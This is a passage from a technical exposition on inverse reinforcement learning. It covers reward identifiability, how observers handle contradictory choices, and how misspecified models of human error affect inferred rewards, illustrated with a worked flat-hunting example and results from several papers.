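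The case for the method is stronger with a softmax likelihood. Choi and Kim show that several earlier algorithms, including one of Ng and Russell's, amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood. The search is also fast. It climbs the posterior density step by step, and it doesn't need to solve the MDP again as long as the new reward satisfies the consistency constraints of a policy it has already found.

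Their experiments used grids divided into square regions, with an unknown reward weight for each region. The data were ten 50-step trajectories from an optimal policy. The table shows how much the learnt policy lost under the true reward. The first two columns of results use the distribution that generated the weights as the prior, and the last two use a uniform prior.

| Grid and number of weights | Mean, true prior | Most probable, true prior | Mean, uniform prior | Most probable, uniform prior |
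|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 by 24, 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 by 24, 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 by 32, 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 by 32, 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The most probable reward did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and only it had results for the largest numbers of weights. But the means came from a random walk with limited time to explore, and the likelihood assumed softmax errors although the demonstrator was optimal. If the prior and likelihood had been right and the calculation exact, no other method could have had a lower expected loss than the mean. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the most probable reward is easier to compute, but not that it is the better target.

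### When part of the choice is unseen

The posterior mean can contradict the behaviour even under the zero-or-one likelihood if the observer sees only part of the behaviour. Suppose a visitor passes up an option worth 0, goes through a door, and then chooses between payoffs x and y, but the observer doesn't see which one the visitor takes. The constraint is max(x, y) ≥ 0, so the feasible set is an L-shape made up of three of the plane's four quadrants.

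With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the mean is (1/6, 1/6), which satisfies the constraint. But suppose the observer knows that the visitor likes one of the two payoffs and hates the other, so the only candidates are (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5), which are equally likely. The mean is then (−0.25, −0.25), which violates the constraint. An agent that plans with this mean stays outside and takes the 0, although the visitor went in.

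The agent is right to stay outside, even though this looks like what Choi and Kim warned about. The visitor knew which payoff to take and got 0.5, but the agent would have to guess, with an expected payoff of −0.25. If it acted on whichever of the two candidate rewards it picked as the most probable, it would go in and guess. Planning with the mean reward therefore still minimises the expected loss, even though the mean does not explain the visitor's behaviour. An observer who wants to describe what the visitor likes should report the two candidates separately.

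The agent's decision depends on it learning nothing more about the visitor's taste. If it could find out the visitor's taste once inside, going in would be worth 0.5.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* finds that the reward that best protects against the worst case may lie outside the feasible set. The same example illustrates this. Let x and y again be anywhere between −1 and 1 with max(x, y) ≥ 0. An agent that commits to x could lose 2, if x is −1 and y is 1, while an agent that stays outside can lose at most 1. If the agent has to settle on one option, the worst-case rule therefore has it stay outside. But staying outside is the only optimal choice only if x and y are both negative, which the constraint rules out. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, since nearly all earlier work looked for a reward inside the feasible set.

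### Watching the demonstrator in varied situations

All these rules choose among rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well, but observing choices in new situations can rule some of those rewards out. If the flat-hunter chooses between a hundred different pairs of flats, each pair has an angle at which the two flats are equally good. Each choice shows which side of that angle the flat-hunter's own angle is on. If these dividing angles are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 90 degrees, the interval that must contain the flat-hunter's angle is on average about 2 degrees wide.

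Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this for their optimisation problems. In any one situation, some set of weight vectors leads to the same best decision as the true vector. An observer who sees the best decision in each situation can narrow the candidates to the intersection of these sets, which shrinks to the true vector alone as situations accumulate. The proof assumes that every wrong vector has a neighbourhood in which all vectors lead to a different decision from the true one in situations that occur with positive probability. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover all the vectors outside any small region around the true one, and each neighbourhood is eventually ruled out by some situation.

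An observer who can choose the situations needs far fewer of them, because each choice can halve the remaining range of angles, much as Melo and Lopes's questions halve a list of candidates. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) similarly prove that an observer who can set an MDP's transition probabilities freely can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a logarithmic number of experiments. When only certain environments are available, always picking the most informative one is close to the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Amin, Jiang and Singh, also uses several tasks, and aims to predict what the demonstrator would want in new ones, whereas earlier work with several environments only tried to reproduce good behaviour in those environments.

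*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two environments can be enough if the demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the observer knows the size of the bonus, the action probabilities determine every loss exactly, and only the values V remain unknown. A second environment has its own unknown values, but both sets of values must give the same reward for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns.

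These equations can never determine all 20 unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that one degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change behaviour in any environment. The reward is identified up to that constant exactly when the equations fix the other 19 unknowns. The two environments may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both, but not every difference is enough. For example, if two actions have the same effects as each other in both environments, the equations for one action add nothing to those for the other.

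Another ambiguity remains if the demonstrator is exactly optimal, because its choices never show how strongly it cares. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work had shown that observing behaviour in suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to a scale factor and an added constant. Shutting the cat's rooms in turn would reveal only how the cat ranks them. To learn whether the study is closer in value to the kitchen or to the balcony, the owner would need a situation that trades one difference against the other, such as a door that leads at random to either the kitchen or the balcony.

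Real recordings from several environments may not fit any single reward exactly, because each gives only an estimate of the demonstrator's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore looks for the reward with the smallest total suboptimality gap across the demonstrators. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the observer only has to learn the weights.

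All these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrators discount the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where it doesn't. In one small test environment with two demonstrators, for every pair of discount factors that the observer might assume, right or wrong, exactly one reward reproduced both policies, apart from an added constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. An observer that assumed the wrong discount factors would thus find a unique reward that explained everything it had seen, and might have no reason to doubt it.

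## What a contradictory observation does to the posterior

Choosing among rewards that all explain the behaviour is one dispute. Another is what to conclude when no reward explains it.

The flat-hunter's first two choices, C from A, B and C, and then A over D, left angles from 33.7 to 41.6 degrees. Suppose that a week later only B and C are on offer, and the person takes B. This choice is optimal if

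sin t ≥ 0.6 cos t + 0.6 sin t,

so tan t ≥ 3/2 and t ≥ 56.3 degrees. No angle satisfies all three constraints. The feasible set is empty, its prior probability is zero, and the strict posterior, which divides by that probability, is undefined.

The first and third choices conflict even if we ignore the scores. The person took C when B was on offer, and later took B when C was on offer. Unless they value the two flats equally, no fixed ranking explains both choices, so adding scores for rent or balconies would not help. Perhaps the person made a mistake, or their tastes changed, or C only looked good next to A. It's also possible that C was no longer available at the third choice and we didn't know. In that case, we learn nothing about the angle from the choice of B, and the first two choices are consistent with each other.

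### Comparing the repairs

An observer who attributes contradictory choices to occasional slips can count the choices that each angle fails to explain. With a slip rate of 10%, the chooser picks the best flat on offer with probability 0.9, and the other flats share the remaining 0.1.

| Angle (degrees) | C from A, B and C | A over D | B over C | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33.7 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 14% |
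| 33.7 to 41.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 60% |
| 41.6 to 56.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 12% |
| 56.3 to 90 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0045 | 14% |

The second range gets the most probability, although it is the narrowest, because it is the only range that leaves just one choice unexplained. This observer concludes that taking B over C was probably the mistake. With a slip rate of 1%, the same range would get 94%, so an observer who thinks mistakes are rarer is more confident about which choice was the mistake.

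An observer with a tolerance accepts any angle t at which no choice loses more than that tolerance. Above 41.6 degrees, the loss from choosing A over D is 0.9 sin t − 0.8 cos t, which rises with t. Below 56.3 degrees, the loss from choosing B over C is 0.6 cos t − 0.4 sin t, which falls with t. The two losses are equal when tan t = 14/13, at 47.1 degrees, where each is 0.115, so 0.115 is the smallest tolerance that can accommodate all three choices. With a tolerance of 0.15, the posterior is uniform from 44.3 to 48.8 degrees and assigns zero probability to the whole range that the first observer favoured.

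The softmax likelihood with β = 10 peaks at 42.6 degrees. It gives 31% of the posterior to the range from 33.7 to 41.6 degrees and 49% to the range from there to 56.3. The next table shows what the two disputed choices cost the person at the angles each method favours. (The choice of C costs nothing at any of them.)

| Method | Favoured angle | Loss from A over D | Loss from B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
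| Slip rate of 10% | 33.7 to 41.6 | 0 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 42.6 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Smallest tolerance per choice | 47.1 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Smallest tolerance for the total loss | 41.6 | 0 | 0.18 |

The slip model penalises the number of errors, regardless of size, so it favours one large error over two small ones. A tolerance per choice limits the largest error, so it favours adding a second error if that makes the first one smaller. Softmax weights each error by its loss. As β grows, the posterior's peak moves towards the angle with the smallest total loss, which a tolerance for the total loss also favours. Chan and colleagues make the same point about inverse optimisation, where different loss functions yield different estimates from the same decisions.

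If tastes fluctuate from day to day, there may have been no mistake. If that fluctuation has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the most likely average angle is about 48 degrees.

The disagreement affects what an assistant should do for this person, who prefers A to D at 37 degrees but D to A at 47.1 degrees. Three choices cannot settle which repair is right, but offering B and C again would help. The earlier choice of B looks like a slip if the person now takes C, but not if they take B every time.

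### Is an empty set a useful warning?

If the feasible set is empty, the observer knows that at least one assumption is false. Softmax provides no such signal, because every choice has a positive probability under every reward, so the posterior always exists.

Suppose the flat-hunter faces each of the three choices a hundred times and decides the same way each time. The softmax posterior with β = 10 then puts 95% of its probability within about 1.5 degrees of 42.6. At 42.6 degrees, the model gives B only a 15% chance of being chosen over C, although the person chose B every time. The observer is therefore almost certain of an angle that predicts this choice badly. A different β would not help, because the person can favour A over D only below 41.6 degrees and B over C only above 56.3, and no angle satisfies both.

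*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same behaviour in inverse problems generally. When the model is wrong, the standard posterior concentrates on a single "least bad" parameter as the data grow. The paper compares this posterior with an alternative that stays wide when no single parameter predicts the data well.

The empty set is only a crude warning, though. A single misread listing can empty the set, so a long record of real choices will eventually do so regardless of what else is right or wrong. A mistake can also leave the set non-empty, as when the flat-hunter with a true angle of 50 degrees mistakenly took A over D. And the warning works only if the observer has ruled out indifference. If the observer allowed both weights to be zero, all three choices would be optimal in that case because every flat would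 be worth the same, and the strict posterior would put all its probability on a person who doesn't care where they live.

Defenders of softmax can reply that the observer should test the model by fitting the reward to some of the choices and checking how well the fitted model predicts the rest. In the example, the gap between a predicted 15% and an observed 100% would immediately reveal the failure and show which choice the model gets wrong, but an occasional slip would hardly affect the result.

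*Active Inference with People* (2026) recommends running such checks during an experiment, because an adaptive experiment uses the model to choose the next question, so a bad model leads to bad data. Halfway through one of the paper's experiments, the predictions matched the outcomes well but were slightly too cautious, which suggested adding a parameter for how sharply responses vary. The check tests the statistical model and any approximation in the calculation together, so a failure could come from either. *Detecting Model Misspecification* adds that misspecification is harder to detect when the observer estimates many parameters.

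### Random and systematic errors

Random errors become less harmful as the data grow, provided the observer models them roughly correctly. If a flat-hunter with an angle of 50 degrees follows the softmax model with β = 10, they choose A over D 15% of the time. An observer who knows β and sees this choice often enough can infer the angle from the 15%.

Now suppose the person views every flat on a Sunday, when the busy road outside A is empty. They think A's quiet score is 0.5 when it is really 0. A then seems worth 1.03 to them and D 0.82, so they choose A 89% of the time. An observer who knows A's real score will infer an angle of 32 degrees from this frequency. Seeing more choices will only make the observer more certain that the person cares little about quiet.

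The observer would not find the error by testing predictions only on A and D, because an angle of 32 degrees predicts the 89% exactly. To find it, the observer would have to compare other flats or notice that the person complains about the noise after moving in.

Human errors are often of this second kind. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, list overvaluing near-term rewards, excessive optimism and overestimating one's control over chance events. Overestimating control could make a gambler appear to enjoy losing money. An observer who models the bias correctly can avoid this mistake. Hong and colleagues also cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that demonstrations with a known type of irrationality can reveal more about the reward than optimal ones.

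### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the observer cannot learn both the biases and the preferences from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

We can model a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Behaviour alone rules out no reward, because whatever π is, any reward fits it when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

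Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's point that facts alone do not imply what ought to be. The problem is worse than the ambiguities under exact optimality because observing the person in more environments need not reduce it. They also cite a result showing that if every reward remains possible, any policy an assistant follows will, under some reward, have at least half the largest possible loss.

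The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They identify three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
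- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward reversed.

Each degenerate pair needs only a few lines of code on top of a program for π. No pair that fits π can be much simpler than π, because running the pair's planner on its reward produces π. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. This holds even if the shortest program for π contains a realistic planner and a realistic reward, since the first degenerate pair can use that entire program as its planner.

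Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If planner p with reward R fits the behaviour, so does reward −R with a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before applying p, and this reversal adds very little code. For example, a flat-hunter who likes size and quiet and chooses well behaves the same as one who hates both and chooses as badly as possible.

These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward have short programs. Designing a language in which the true pair has the shortest program would require knowing the true pair.

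Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair that matches our ordinary judgements about someone is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to account for an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this argument is a conjecture. The result about opposite rewards does not depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity cannot determine which pair is correct.

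An assumption about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, can settle it. They note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. All the repairs above contain one. In the flat example, softmax with β = −10 and reversed weights gives exactly the same probabilities as β = 10 with the original weights. The observer rules out the first version by assuming, rather than observing, that people tend to choose what they like.

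An observer's model can also include particular biases. Evans and colleagues, whose 2015 work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, infer preferences together with short-sighted planning and a form of discounting that makes people inconsistent over time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes attempts to learn biases more generally, from demonstrations of similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, it concludes that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

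The theorem limits what an observer can claim, but it is not a reason to abandon the inference. An inferred reward always depends on an assumption about how people go wrong, and observing more of the same behaviour cannot confirm that assumption.

### Wrong models that still give usable rewards

If the observer's model will always be somewhat wrong, we need to know which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data, knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, and finds a reward that would produce it under the assumed model. They ask whether this reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one or, as a stricter test, must rank all policies in the same order.

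| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Softmax | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong inverse temperature |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | No simple description | Only a wrong size of bonus |

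The cliff walker who follows the slip model stays on the path 90% of the time, steps into the puddle 5% of the time and steps off the cliff 5% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 2 infers that either mistake reduces the reward by ln(18)/2, or about 1.4. The observer identifies the best action correctly, which is reassuring, but thinks that a puddle is as bad as a fall. An assistant that used this reward would be safe while the path was open, but if a landslide blocked the path, it would have no reason to prefer the puddle to the cliff.

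These guarantees hold only if the assumed model can reproduce the observed policy under some reward. The flat-hunter's three choices, repeated a hundred times, break this condition because no single angle produces them. The observer could restore it by treating each set of flats on offer as its own state and allowing a separate reward for every state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is then a softmax policy for some reward.

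But if for every possible behaviour there is a reward that reproduces it, then with enough data the fitted model will predict new choices in familiar situations perfectly, however wrong its account of the errors is. Checking predictions therefore tests that account seriously only if the reward has few free parameters, as in the flat example, or if the new choices come from different situations.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker requirement. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. But the guarantee fails as soon as one optimal policy differs, so the 2022 results do not distinguish small errors in the reward from large ones.

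### How small errors can become large ones

The follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of the error. It strips both rewards of the parts that never affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale, then takes half the distance between the stripped rewards. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the stripped rewards.

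They prove that, by this measure, tiny changes in the demonstrator's policy can produce errors arbitrarily close to 1 under any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, such as softmax. For example, one cat might prefer the study to the kitchen by 0.001, while another prefers the kitchen by the same amount. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the first leaves the kitchen 50.02% of the time and the second 49.98%. Changing either policy by a few hundredths of a percentage point can make the observer confuse the two cats, although their preferences are opposite.

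How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Neither cat would lose much if its owner picked the wrong room. The measure doesn't reflect this because it removes the scale of the reward. Removing the scale makes sense if the observer doesn't know it, but it makes mistakes about nearly indifferent demonstrators look as serious as any others.

The results on parameters are harder to dismiss. If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, the error can be at least 0.5. The cause is the same as in the earlier shaping example, where lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 changed the cat's best policy. Large potentials cancel exactly at one discount factor and leave a large remainder at any other.

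Such rewards are rather strange, and an observer may have good reason to exclude them. If the cat's reward depends only on the room, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will misjudge how strongly the cat prefers a room, but not which room it prefers. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

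### A more optimistic view

Hong and colleagues ask whether a more accurate model of the demonstrator leads to a more accurate inferred reward. They measure model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies, and reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

Hong and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, some true policy is arbitrarily close to the model but leads to a large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the true policy only at the exact actions in the data, making them very likely while almost identical actions remain unlikely. They consider this too contrived to occur in practice.

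Their second theorem needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. With c measuring how strongly the condition holds,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies.

Halving the divergence halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also show, for two biases, that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the demonstrator's error about the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

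The bound covers only the error that the wrong model adds, measured against the reward that the correct model would infer from the same data. Both inferred rewards can be far from the truth when data are scarce. The condition also fails in a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues give. Skalse and Abate object that the paper leaves the condition mostly unexamined, assumes that a single reward fits best, and uses a distance that can be small for opposite rewards and large for equivalent ones.

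In every experiment, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, the observer had to infer how much an agent valued a distant goal, given a nearer stopping point worth 1. The agent either underestimated its 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily. In a spacecraft-landing game, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

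Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. For the assumed model, they mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the share of the human policy increased.

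This is good evidence that a better model helps when the observer has only one number to infer. It is weaker evidence that improving a model helps in general, because every step in the experiment led straight towards the right answer. A researcher who corrects one bias and overlooks another may not progress as steadily.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward and look for the worst case, which often involves huge potentials or near indifference. Hong and colleagues infer one parameter at a time from demonstrators with plausible biases. An observer with good reasons to restrict the reward to a few numbers is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues study.

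### Recent tests of the error models

Experiments offer some support for the idea that people's errors depend on the stakes. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses the choices of 221 subjects from El-Gamal and Grether's 1995 study of how people judge evidence. It compares the original threshold model, in which a subject's answer changes when the evidence passes a cut-off, with a structural logit model, in which the probability of an answer changes smoothly. Both have four parameters, and the logit model, a relative of softmax, fits significantly better. Because the subjects were judging evidence rather than revealing what they wanted, the result supports the smooth shape of softmax errors more than the use of softmax to infer rewards.

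Combining the rival error models, softmax and random slips, cannot always make up for a bias missing from the observer's model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who planned with limited attention and so overlooked parts of the scene. An observer who assumed unlimited attention fitted the rewards, the inverse temperature, the slip rate and the discount factor together. Even with the best-fitting values, the observer's model behaved much more noisily than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The scenario was chosen to show that such failures can happen, so it does not show how common they are.

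*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. To follow the softmax model perfectly, an agent would have to know the exact value of every action and choose among them at random. People with limited time and attention usually don't know these values.

Other researchers keep softmax but vary the inverse temperature β between choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with training language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It lowers β for comparisons likely to reflect a bias, so that they count for less. In the flat example, an observer who knew about the Sunday viewings could use a β close to zero for every choice involving A. This removes the misleading evidence, but the observer has to suspect the bias first.

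Another option is to change the people instead of the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) teaches subjects a particular way of comparing outcomes and finds that their choices then fit the corresponding model better. The paper measures fit by the probability that the softmax version gives to the choices and by how often an error-free version predicts them. The second measure does not assume that people's errors follow the softmax form. For subjects steered towards a model, the error-free version predicted about three quarters of the choices. An observer who allowed for no errors would find a contradiction in almost any such set of choices, even though the model describes most of them correctly.

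There is less evidence about tolerances. The experiments by Kim and colleagues used artificial demonstrators with declared limits, so they show that a correct tolerance is useful but not that people's mistakes stay below a fixed limit.
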